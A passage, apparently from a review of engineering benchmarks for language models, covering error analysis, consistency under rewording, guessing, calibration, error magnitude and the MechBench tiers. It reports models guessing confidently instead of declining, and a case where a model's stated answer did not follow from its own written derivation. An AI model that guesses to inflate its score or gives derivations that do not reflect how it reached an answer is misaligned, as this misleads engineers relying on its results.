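| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 73% | 88.4% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 69% | 88.1% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 51% | 89.2% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

The top five models differ by at most two points in accuracy, but the share of templates they solve on all 15 variants ranges from 72% to 90%. Across all eleven models, it ranges from 31% to 90%. No model failed every variant of more than five templates, so most wrong answers are on problems the model can sometimes solve.

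DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same accuracy, but the arithmetic check flagged 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's. Experts reached a decision on 189 flags and confirmed 171 of them as real errors.

Models that display more arithmetic have more chances to be flagged. Qwen has the highest flag rate, at 23.2%, but it also shows about three times as many calculations as DeepSeek. Dividing the flag rate by the number of calculations roughly corrects for this, and gives 2.3 flagged answers per hundred calculations for Qwen, 2.7 for Claude, 3.9 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.2 for DeepSeek. Claude's rate is still about fifteen times DeepSeek's.

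Milestone coverage is harder to interpret. Qwen has the same coverage as GPT-5.4 mini, although its accuracy is seven points lower. Claude's coverage is 2.3 points higher than DeepSeek's, but only 0.2 points higher without the milestones the judge considered unnecessary. The original gap mostly reflects how closely each model follows the reference route.

Accuracy is a good proxy for what experts consider sound reasoning, at least on problems like these. In a separate study, experts judged 300 responses from five other models, and the correctness of the final answer predicted almost perfectly whether they called the reasoning sound (an AUROC of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of the 178 steps they marked wrong in responses with a correct answer, 175 were calculation slips, so faulty physics behind a correct answer was very rare. Gull and colleagues cite a worse record in competition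 mathematics, where up to half of models' correct answers rested on erroneous steps.

Wrong answers often contain much correct work. In the four least accurate models, wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the milestones. Some matches are coincidences, so the researchers also compared each response with the milestones of another variant of the same problem, and found that at most 17.5% matched for these models. Up to a quarter of a model's wrong answers reached every milestone.

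For Claude, 11 of 20 wrong answers did so. Some of these may be near misses, because a milestone can be off by up to 0.5% while certain final answers must match the prescribed digits exactly.

### What went wrong in 137 answers

Coverage can show where a derivation leaves the reference route, but not why. Gull and colleagues therefore had experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Three experts in the relevant branch read each response without knowing which model had written it. They looked for six kinds of error in a fixed order:

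1. A value, constant or equation that exists in no engineering reference (a hallucination)
2. A wrong setup or assumption, such as a wrong boundary condition
3. A wrong formula or principle
4. A wrong or missing unit conversion
5. A wrong sign or direction
6. A mistake in arithmetic or algebra

They categorized each response by the first kind of error they found, so a response with a wrong formula and an arithmetic slip counts only as a wrong formula. Qwen's viscosity answer was not in the sample, but it would presumably count as a unit error, even though its division was also off by eighteen orders of magnitude.

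The experts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912. The table shows the category that at least two of the three experts chose for each answer, and groups the first three kinds of error as conceptual errors. Unit error was not the majority choice for any answer.

| Category | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
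| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Answers read | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 |

The experts classified 87 of the 137 answers (64%) as calculation errors and 39 (28%) as conceptual errors. Since they chose "calculation" only after ruling out everything more fundamental, calculation slips may occur in more than 64% of the answers. In seven cases most experts found no error, so the program had marked down answers that were correct or at least defensible.

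Conceptual errors made up 8% of the experts' verdicts on easy problems, 33% on intermediate ones and 34% on advanced ones. Easy problems often require little more than putting numbers into a formula, which leaves little room for conceptual errors. The figure for easy problems is uncertain because it is based on only 26 answers.

Further experiments by Gull and colleagues support the experts' categories. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma mostly made calculation errors, and letting them reason at length before replying raised their accuracy by 11.8 and 7.0 points. The model with the most conceptual errors, gpt-oss-20b, gained 6.8 points when given the governing equations, partly because it returned fewer empty responses. The equations made little difference to GPT-5.4 mini or Claude.

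Access to a Python interpreter did not help GPT-5.4 mini, even though most of its errors are calculation errors. But the model used the interpreter on only 18% of the items, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of regular use.

The experts read answers that GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma gave without extended reasoning, but the accuracies in the table of eleven models come from runs with extended reasoning. The remaining errors in those runs may be of a different kind.

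### Calculation errors or wrong formulas

Other studies disagree about whether models fail mainly at calculation or at choosing the right theory. In 2024, Kevian and colleagues sorted the failures of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the same problems into seven types. The biggest obstacle was faulty reasoning for GPT-4 and calculation for Claude.

Both models also misread graphs. On one plot, a system's output was as large as its input at a certain frequency, a ratio of 1. GPT-4 read the ratio as about 0.5 and Claude as about 0.006. *EngTrace* cannot detect this weakness because its problems contain no diagrams.

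*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* covers 696 problems with diagrams. In a pilot study, an LLM judge listed the errors in solutions by an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers inspected the list. Arithmetic errors were among the most frequent in every subject. Mechanics of materials, for example, had 80 arithmetic errors and 44 misused stress formulas.

Many solutions contained several errors. In fluid mechanics, wrong formulas and arithmetic errors tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.75. The *EngTrace* experts would have recorded only the wrong formula in such a solution, so counts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

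The researchers then developed a method that scores a solution in eight stages, such as assumptions, choice of equation and algebra. An LLM judge starts each stage at 10 points and deducts for errors. A formula then lowers the score of any stage that depends on earlier ones:

adjusted score = own score × (average adjusted score of the stages it depends on) / 10

Flawless algebra that depends on two stages with adjusted scores of 4 and 6, for example, gets 10 × 5/10 = 5. This is reasonable for judging a whole solution, since correct algebra on a wrong equation has little use, but it makes the individual stages hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lowest score was 2.74, for algebra, but errors in earlier stages may account for part of that loss.

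The total also depends heavily on how the judge works. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10 when the judge scored all eight stages in one pass, but 2.9 with the full method. The paper reports a correlation of 0.975 between the full method and human graders. This is weak support for the lower score because the graders were nine students who each assessed four solutions and could see the method's scores while grading.

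Zheng and colleagues conclude that choosing the wrong formula is the main problem. Their LLM judge scored each response on eight qualities, weighting the choice of formula at 20%, arithmetic at 15% and the justification of assumptions at 5%. It also labelled the main errors. About 18% of the labels were for a wrong formula, more than for any other error, and about 14% were for invented formulas, constants or laws.

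However, a length limit cut off the judge's output before these labels for 40% of the GPT-5.2 responses it scored and 46% of the Claude Opus 4.5 responses. If the missing labels had a different mix of errors from the recorded ones, the ranking of error types could change.

Zheng and colleagues also gave two models a calculator. The models' process scores rose by only 2.1 and 2.7 points out of 100, which the researchers took as evidence that arithmetic plays a small part. But arithmetic counts for only 15% of the process score, so a calculator could do little to raise it.

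The effect looks larger in the final answers. With the calculator, the share of GPT-5.2's answers within 1% of the reference rose from 52.4% to 57.1%, twice the gain from a sheet of common formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from the sheet (7.2 points) than from the calculator (4.8 points).

The studies probably disagree partly because their subjects differ. Hypersonic problems often require choosing between theories that hold at different speeds, while some *EngTrace* questions, such as the viscosity problem, supply the formula.

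In *TPS-CalcBench*, the twelve ranked models come in the same order by process score as by the share of answers within 1% of the reference, except that the last two tie at zero on the second measure. Answer checking alone would therefore have been enough to rank these models, though the process score may still help explain why a model fails.

### Missing steps and partial credit

Düzkar (2026) found that models most often went wrong on *ThermoQA*, a set of 293 thermodynamics problems, by omitting steps. In the multi-step problems, each step has a weight, from 1 for a basic property of the fluid up to 6 for a final result such as efficiency. The score is the total weight of the correct steps divided by the total weight of all steps. Models often gave no value for a step, but the values they did give were usually within the 2% tolerance.

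Düzkar suggests that models skip the rest of a calculation when they cannot work out a value it depends on. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. In problems on complete power and refrigeration cycles, errors in a machine's ideal exit state had a correlation of 0.94 with errors in its actual exit state.

Some errors were conceptual. The work needed to drive a compressor is the ideal work divided by the efficiency, but models often multiplied by it, which is correct for a turbine. If the ideal work is 50 kilojoules per kilogram and the efficiency is 80%, dividing gives the correct result of 62.5, while multiplying gives 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used formulas for a constant heat capacity in problems that specified a variable one.

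Weighted steps can make a harder problem look easier. Grok 4 scored 82.2% on component problems that asked only for an energy balance, but 94.3% on those that also asked for entropy and lost useful work. The added steps have high weights and mostly apply simple formulas to values the model has already found. A model that earned 7 of 10 points on the energy balance would score 70% on that alone, but 85% if it also earned all 10 points on the added steps.

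### What step scoring misses

Milestone coverage penalises valid shortcuts. One *EngTrace* problem gives the velocity components of a flow as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at x = 1.3 and y = 1.1. Vorticity is the rate at which v changes with x minus the rate at which u changes with y. The reference solution evaluates the two rates as 2.6 and −1.3 and subtracts them to get 3.9. One model simplified the difference to 3x and then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its answer and derivation were correct, but its coverage was 1/3 because it stated only one of the three milestones.

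The judge is supposed to recognise such shortcuts, though the model gets no credit for a milestone ruled unnecessary. The judge also misses some shortcuts. When experts checked milestones it had marked as missing, a third of their verdicts were that the model's route had not needed the milestone.

The checks for faulty steps miss most errors in correct answers. Besides the arithmetic check, Gull and colleagues use an LLM judge to look for errors in the remaining steps. In the study of 300 responses, the two checks together found 36% of the steps that experts had marked wrong in correct answers, and about 30% of their flags were false. The current version of the arithmetic check finds 43% on its own. The flag rates in the table of eleven models therefore probably understate how many correct answers contain an error.

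A numerical check cannot detect a misstated rule if the numbers are right. To test their checks, the researchers changed one correct step to read "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m", where R is a channel's hydraulic radius, A its flow area and P its wetted perimeter. The formula should be A / P, but the step divides the area, 6.48, by the perimeter, 7.5, so the result is correct. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 flagged the error when shown the step alone, but the judge that *EngTrace* uses did not. An engineer who copied the formula into a spreadsheet would get 1.16 instead of 0.864.

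### What a derivation reveals about the model

A written derivation may not show how the model reached its answer. Many current models reason at length before they reply, and the *EngTrace* checks cover only the reply. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically produced about 3,060 tokens per problem, of which about 2,380 were reasoning before the reply. It may have corrected its arithmetic there before replying, which could explain its low flag rate.

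GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation. On a subset of 450 items, extended reasoning raised its accuracy from 95.1% to 99.7% and cut the share of correct answers with an arithmetic flag from 11.7% to 2.7%. By contrast, *ThermoQA* also searches the reasoning text when the provider makes it available, so a model can earn credit for a value that its reply omits.

Sometimes the derivation clearly did not produce the answer. Qwen's written division for the viscosity gives a value far too large for a gas, but the model wrote one that looks plausible. Typical values for gas viscosity may have influenced the exponent more than the calculation did.

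On the step-response problem from Kevian and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus reached the same wrong answer through two different errors. It first left the input out of the calculation. When told the answer was wrong, it included the input but split a fraction incorrectly. The first answer was still in the conversation, which may have led the model to repeat it. When the researchers told it to check how it had split the fraction, it found the correct answer.

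An engineer can check a written derivation and rely on the result if every step holds, even if the model reached that result another way. But a sound derivation is weaker evidence that the model's next answer will be correct, because the model may not have used that derivation to solve the problem.

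## What an average hides: uneven knowledge, inconsistency and guessing

A model's overall accuracy on a benchmark predicts its next answer well only if the question resembles the average item. A model that scores 60% may be almost perfect on half the topics and poor on the rest, or may solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another. Accuracy scoring also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

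### Strong and weak topics

Claude 3 Opus's 58.5% accuracy on control problems in 2024 is an average of very uneven results. Kevian and colleagues broke the results down by topic, and also counted how many answers were correct once they had told the model to check the wrong ones.

| Topic | Problems | With a plot or diagram | Correct at first | Correct after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background mathematics | 28 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
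| Stability | 19 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| Time response | 21 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Control system design | 24 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Bode analysis | 15 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain and phase margins | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| System sensitivity | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Five other topics | 28 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| All | 147 | 26 | 86 | 101 |

Claude solved 52 of 68 problems (76%) on mathematics, stability and time response combined. It solved only 10 of 39 (26%) on design and Bode analysis, which uses plots of how a system responds at different frequencies. An engineer who mostly tunes controllers would have greatly overestimated Claude's performance on that work by relying on the average.

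Claude solved only 13.3% of the Bode problems, which probably has more to do with reading graphs than with understanding frequency response. Of the 15 problems, 13 include a plot or diagram, and the model was poor at reading plots. It solved 6 of the 9 problems on gain and phase margins, which draw on much the same theory but come without plots.

Claude's best topic was system sensitivity, where it solved all three problems. A model with a 58.5% chance of solving each problem would do the same one time in five, so chance can easily explain the 100% score. Claude's score on the Bode problems, two of 15 (13.3%), is hard to explain by chance, because the same model would solve two or fewer only about four times in 10,000.

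Somewhat later models were also weak at control. On *EngiBench*, large models scored above 85% on chemical and biological problems but only 60–70% on systems and control, the category with more than half of the problems.

The last column of the table shows accuracy after checking, but Kevian and colleagues asked for a check only when experts had already marked the answer wrong, so the score could not fall. Claude's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 68.7%, with almost half of the gain coming from design problems. GPT-4 gained only two points. A user who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to ask for a check every time. If Claude had then changed 15 of its 86 correct answers (17%) to wrong ones, the whole gain would have disappeared.

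### Missing knowledge or trouble with the set-up

A topic score shows where a model fails but not why. *EngiBench* tries to separate the causes with three rewritten versions of each problem in its two easier levels. The first changes the wording, the numbers or both. The second puts the relevant formulas, constants and unit conversions before the question. The third leaves only the mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 models, none newer than 2025.

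| Version | Single-step problems | Multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Small changes | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

Small changes to the problems test whether a model has memorised the answer or depends on surface details. Accuracy drops by 1.4 points on single-step problems and 5.0 on multi-step ones. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting prompt, which also asked for answers "as difficult as possible".

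Supplying the knowledge should help only where a model lacked it or failed to recall it. The measured gain depends on the baseline. *EngiBench* compares the 68.6% score on multi-step problems with the knowledge supplied to the 61.6% score after small changes to the problems, a gain of 7.0 points. The gain over the original problems is only 2.0 points. The originals look like the fairer baseline, since the prompt that supplies the knowledge repeats the original question exactly. But the dataset also includes changed problems with the knowledge added, and *EngiBench* does not specify whether it scored those or the originals with the knowledge added.

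The mathematical version tests whether a model can do the calculation once someone else has set it up. For example, one problem asks for the length of a platform 2 metres wide that sinks 0.01 metres into water under a load of 60 kilograms. The solver has to realise that the displaced water weighs as much as the load. The mathematical version provides the equation, x = 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000), and leaves only the arithmetic (the answer is 3).

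On multi-step problems, accuracy is 12.6 points higher in this form than in the original, so many of these models' errors came before the calculation. The experts who reviewed wrong answers for *EngTrace* found mostly calculation errors instead, but those answers came from newer models, and some of the problems supplied the formula.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Small changes to the original multi-step problems lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 48.7% to 37.3%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 1.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.9% with the knowledge supplied and 69.4% on the mathematics alone.

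None of these figures shows how many individual problems went from right to wrong. A drop of 1.4 points could mean that 1.4% of the problems went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 11.4% went from right to wrong and 10% went from wrong to right.

### Measuring consistency

Researchers can count such changes only by comparing a model's answers to different versions of the same item. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for six general benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini generated rewordings of each question, such as "Which city is France's capital?" for "What is the capital of France?". The researchers discarded near-copies and kept only rewordings that other language models judged equivalent to the original.

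Let aᵢ be the share of wordings of item i that a model answers correctly. Two measures of consistency follow:

all-wordings share = share of items with aᵢ = 1

any-wording share = share of items with aᵢ > 0

Ordinary accuracy uses only the original wording. Since that wording is among those tested, a model that solves an item in every wording also solves the original, and a model that solves the original has solved at least one wording. Therefore

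all-wordings share ≤ accuracy ≤ any-wording share

On 902 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the medians for 21 models were 77.8%, 93.8% and 97.8%. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had originally solved, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had originally failed. The medians were much further apart on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, at 18.5%, 49.3% and 76.6%.

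Gains and losses can cancel out in the total. In an earlier study by the same group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common result across all wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA by either method, but 22 of the 385 questions counted as correct only by the first method and another 22 only by the second.

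Repeating a question in the same wording misses much of a model's inconsistency. When Qwen-3 8B answered the same TruthfulQA question twice in the same wording, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of cases. With two different wordings, this happened in 17.2%.

Engineering benchmarks more often test consistency by changing the numbers in a problem. *EngTrace*, for example, counts the templates a model solves on all 15 variants. *Benchmarking the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Transportation System Engineering*, a 2024 benchmark by several of the ControlBench researchers, also covers consistency. *EngiBench* lists that benchmark among its single-discipline predecessors.

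### Equal accuracy, different consistency

Suppose two models answer 100 items. Model A solves 80 of them in every wording and the other 20 in none. Model B solves 60 in every wording and the other 40 in half of the wordings. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%.

Now suppose that each model answers every item in k different wordings, chosen independently. On average,

share correct all k times = mean of aᵢᵏ

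share correct at least once = mean of 1 − (1 − aᵢ)ᵏ

With k = 5, both figures are 80% for model A. For model B, the share correct all five times is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5⁵ = 61%, and the share correct at least once is 0.60 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 99%.

Model B is the better choice if someone can recognise a correct answer. An engineer who can test controller designs in simulation, for example, could keep asking it for designs until one passes. Model A is better if an automated process needs five correct answers in a row and nobody checks them.

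Model B's errors are also easier to catch. An engineer could ask each question in two wordings and accept only answers that agree. If model A repeats the same wrong answer each time, all 100 of its answers pass this check, and 20 are wrong. On its 40 unstable items, model B would on average be right twice on 10, wrong twice on 10 and inconsistent on 20. Even if its two wrong answers always matched, the engineer would accept 80 answers, 10 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers would be 12.5% instead of 20%, though the engineer would have to solve the other 20 items another way.

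Real models can differ in this way too. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B have almost the same average score across all wordings of a set of MMLU questions. When each question is asked in five wordings, Llama-3 8B is 10.0 points ahead on the share of questions answered correctly every time and 9.3 points behind on the share answered correctly at least once. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models with average scores within two points of each other, and the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of those pairs. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs.

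### When a rewording changes the question

A faulty rewording can make a model look inconsistent even when it has answered each question correctly. Human annotators compared 380 pairs of GSM8K wordings and agreed with the automatic checks on 97.7% of them, so about 2.3% of the accepted rewordings may change the question slightly. If a question has six rewordings, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.977⁶, or 13%. Not every fault changes the answer, but faulty rewordings could explain a good part of the 16-point gap between the median accuracy and the median share of questions answered correctly in every wording.

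The earlier study supports this explanation. It used a single language model to judge whether wordings were equivalent, and on GSM8K the annotators agreed with the result only 92.4% of the time. Without extended reasoning, no model in that study had an all-wordings share above 70.0%, not even GPT-4.1, whose accuracy was 94.0%. In the later study, which had stricter checks, the median share was 77.8%. Thirteen of the 21 models appear in both studies, so the share must have risen from 70.0% or less to 77.8% or more for at least three of them. The later study also used slightly fewer wordings per question, which makes it easier to answer all of them correctly.

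Faghih and colleagues also tried stricter checks in the earlier study and considered their conclusions unchanged. That is true for the weaker models. GPT-3.5's answer to the original question disagreed with its majority answer on about 13% of GSM8K questions under either set of checks. But for GPT-4.1-Mini, the share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% under the stricter checks. When a model makes few mistakes of its own, faulty rewordings cause a larger share of its apparent inconsistency, much as flawed items account for a larger share of a strong model's failures.

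Rewording questions would need even more care in an engineering benchmark, because replacing "deflection" with "displacement", for example, could change the expected sign. A domain expert should therefore review the rewordings as well as the original item.

### Guessing

A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0 on accuracy. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing adds 0.1 points on average and never lowers the score. A developer who wants the highest accuracy should therefore train the model to answer every question.

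The earlier study also recorded how often models declined to answer questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The guess rate in the table is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not answer correctly:

guess rate = wrong / (wrong + no answer)

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Guess rate | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 81% | −11.7 |
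| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 30% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 15.7% | 79.9% | 4.4% | 95% | −64.2 |

GPT-4o is only about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1-Mini, but GPT-4.1-Mini gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-4o would also beat GPT-4.1, which is almost twice as accurate as GPT-4o.

In general, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs k points, a model with a chance p of being right gains from answering only if

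p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong load rating could do far more harm than a wrong suggestion in a brainstorming session.

Current models still differ widely in how much they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calls the guess rate on its AA-Omniscience test the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

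A model with a lower guess rate can still answer fewer questions correctly. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and has a guess rate of 59% answers 18% of all questions wrongly. One that answers 40% correctly and has a guess rate of 4% answers only 2% wrongly, but leaves 58% unanswered.

A model can also raise its accuracy score by guessing more often. When Faghih and colleagues had models write rewordings of a SimpleQA question before answering it, accuracy rose for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was correct. GPT-4o, the exception, lost 2.5 points of accuracy but gave 6.6 points fewer wrong answers, which many users would prefer.

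Declining to answer is sometimes the correct response to an engineering question. Some *MechBench* items deliberately omit a condition and give a model credit for noticing the omission, but most numerical items cannot credit a justified refusal.

### Stated confidence

Kevian and colleagues also asked for a confidence score with each answer, and found that confident answers were more likely to be correct. But confident mistakes were common in all three models. Claude 3 Opus reported 95% confidence in its wrong answer to the step-response problem described earlier. On the cruise-control problem, GPT-4 reported 40% confidence in a reply that contained no gains.

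Examples like these don't show how reliable the confidence scores are overall, which is why *Humanity's Last Exam* reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But low calibration error alone doesn't make the scores useful. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first reports 60% confidence every time. The second reports 95% for 60 answers, of which 57 are correct, and 7.5% for the other 40, of which 3 are correct. Both have zero calibration error, but only the second model's scores help a reader tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

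Both models have a calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence scores help an engineer decide which answers to check. Checking its 40 low-confidence answers leaves 3 errors among the other 60, while checking any 40 of the first model's answers leaves about 24. A benchmark that reports calibration should therefore also report accuracy on the model's highest-confidence answers.

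### The size of an error

On a numerical item, accuracy treats a near miss and an answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand alike. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured how far wrong a model's answers were on a statistical task from a 2016 competition. The contestants, teams of statisticians, had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets without seeing the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. They measured a program's typical error as

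error = √( mean of ((estimate − true effect) / σ)² )

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in a dataset. On this scale, 0.8 would be a large treatment effect.

Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and collected 20 programs.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Error similar to middle-ranked human entries | 8 |
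| Larger error, but not extreme | 4 |
| Error between 3 and 219 billion standard deviations | 5 |
| Did not run | 3 |

If only the first group counted as correct, the model's accuracy would be 40%. That figure treats the three programs that did not run, and so could not mislead anyone, the same as the five that ran and produced useless estimates. An average error would be no better as a summary. For the 17 programs that ran, it is about 19 billion standard deviations, and two programs account for almost all of it.

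The results also suggest when large errors are likely. The eight better programs all used an existing software package for the statistical method. The five with extreme errors were among the nine working programs in which the model had written a different method from scratch.

Even a continuous measure can miss a failure. The programs also had to give a range that would contain the true effect 95% of the time. One program's ranges contained it close to 95% of the time, but they were more than 65 billion standard deviations wide.

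The errors in the human entries varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.029. However, each team chose what to enter, while the researchers scored every program the model wrote. The study covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't show how often current models make such errors in engineering.

A moderate error can be more dangerous than a huge one, because people tend to notice absurd results. Suppose a beam can safely carry 100.0 kilonewtons and the tolerance is 0.2%. Answers of 99.5, 80, 130 and 40,000 would all score 0. An answer of 99.5 is harmless, 80 wastes steel, and 40,000 is too absurd for an engineer to use. The most dangerous answer is 130, because it looks plausible and could lead someone to overload the beam.

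A scoring program that compares each number with the reference could easily report how many answers were more than 10% too high and how many were more than 10% too low. But a domain expert would have to record which direction is unsafe for each item, since overestimating a beam's strength is dangerous while overestimating the load on it is usually not.

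## Exam questions and engineering work

In most benchmark questions, someone has already chosen the quantity to find, supplied the data and made sure that an answer exists. Engineers at work have to do much of this themselves before they can solve a problem. Whether a high score predicts engineering ability is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a written driving test is a valid measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules but a poor measure of how well they drive.

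A test can lack construct validity because it omits part of the ability it is meant to measure. A set of calculations, for example, doesn't test whether a model can decide what to calculate. Scores can also depend on something irrelevant to that ability, such as whether the model puts its answer in the format the grading program requires.

A graduate who passes an engineering exam has usually also worked in a laboratory, finished projects and dealt with equipment that didn't work as planned, so the exam partly predicts skills it doesn't test. Even so, US states generally require several years of work experience before they license an engineer. A language model can reach the same score without that background, so evidence that an exam predicts ability in people doesn't apply to models. Researchers have to test the same models on both exam questions and engineering tasks and compare the results.

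### The two tiers of MechBench

*MechBench*, by Xia and colleagues, covers the narrow field of parallel mechanisms. Its standard tier has 1,791 questions, which models answer by choosing an option, filling in a missing word or number, or writing an explanation. Its challenge tier has 550 questions in nine executable tasks, where a program can build the mechanism and test the model's answer on it.

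More than half of the challenge questions (about 293) are on mobility analysis. In one, three limbs connect a base to a platform, and each limb has a universal joint and a sliding joint. The model has to count the independent motions that the joints seem to allow at first, those that remain after a more exact calculation, and those that reach the platform. It also has to describe the platform's motion as a set of vectors.

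Another analysis task is to work out the path of a mechanism's endpoint. In the design tasks, the model may have to invent a mechanism that performs a given function or follows a given path, fill in missing joint axes, replace joints, or add or remove a motion. In one question, the model has to give a platform an extra motion by changing the type of at most three joints. The reference solution turns three hinges into sliding joints. For a complete design, the model has to list every link and every joint with its position and axis.

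Xia and colleagues report the overall standard scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and their own model, MechGPT. The other standard scores in the table are calculated from their averages for six topics.

| Model | Standard tier | Challenge tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.1 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81.0 | 8.9 |
| MechGPT | 62.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B Chat | 49.5 | 3.3 |
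| Qwen3-8B Base | 41.4 | 7.4 |

The standard tier predicts the models' ranking on the challenge tier well, but it predicts the size of the gaps between them much less well. The top three models come in the same order on both tiers, and the rank correlation across all seven is 0.93. However, the top three are less than one point apart on the standard tier and nearly 13 points apart on the challenge tier.

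Two pairs of models also switch order between the tiers. GPT-OSS 20B leads MechGPT by almost 19 points on the standard tier but scores half as much on the challenge tier. Qwen3-8B Chat, a version trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, beats the Base version on the standard tier but loses to it on the challenge tier. Training on the field's literature also did not help on every task. MechGPT, which Xia and colleagues built from the Base version, scored only 25.0 at completing unfinished mechanisms, compared with 51.9 for the Base version.

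The name of a question category is a poor guide to what a model can do. The standard tier includes 94 questions on synthesis and design trade-offs, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.5 on them, higher than on basic terms and symbols (88.4). But it averaged about 61 on the challenge questions other than mobility analysis, most of which require an actual design.

### Harder scoring or missing ability

The two tiers also differ in how strictly they score answers, so part of the 36-point drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's score may not reflect a lack of ability. The best evidence comes from 214 mobility questions on which Xia and colleagues compared the individual checks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed every scalar check, which compares a single number such as the count of independent motions, and it always identified the type of motion correctly. But it passed only 51 of the 214 strict geometric checks (23.8%).

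The strict check tests the exact motion of the platform. Engineers describe motion at an instant with six numbers, three for the rotation and three for the velocity of the point at the origin. Rotation about a vertical axis through the origin is (0, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0). Rotation about a parallel axis one metre away in the x direction is (0, 0, 1; 0, −1, 0), because the point at the origin moves sideways. Either way the platform has one independent motion, a rotation, so a model that confused the two axes would pass the scalar checks and fail the strict one.

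The same answers can therefore receive very different scores depending on the weight of the strict check. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 58.9 on mobility analysis. If its pass rates on the 214 questions held for the whole task, and each score combined only the scalar and strict checks, the strict check would carry about 54% of the weight. If it carried 10% instead, the same answers would score 92, and the gap between the tiers on this task would almost disappear.

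But the strict check tests something an engineer building the machine has to know. A tool mounted at the origin would spin on the spot in the first example and swing through an arc with a radius of one metre in the second. On these questions, the lenient score is probably more misleading than the strict one.

Models may still fail the strict check for reasons other than a poor understanding of mechanisms. A model that gave the velocity of the platform's centre instead of the velocity of the point at the origin would write different numbers for the same motion. The checker accepts equivalent sets of vectors, but it doesn't correct for a different reference point. The calculation also requires linear algebra that an engineer would normally leave to software, so a model with the right program might do much better. Xia and colleagues give no scores for human engineers, with or without software.

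Lenient grading on the standard tier explains little of the gap. The expert rescoring described earlier lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average by only 3.7 points.

The questions about paths are stronger evidence that the models lack some ability. On 35 questions about the path of an endpoint, the strongest models usually got the motion at the starting instant right, but no model passed the checks on the path itself. This motion can be a poor guide to the rest of the path. For example, the tip of a horizontal one-metre arm first moves straight up, but after the arm has turned 30° the tip is 13 centimetres away from that vertical line.

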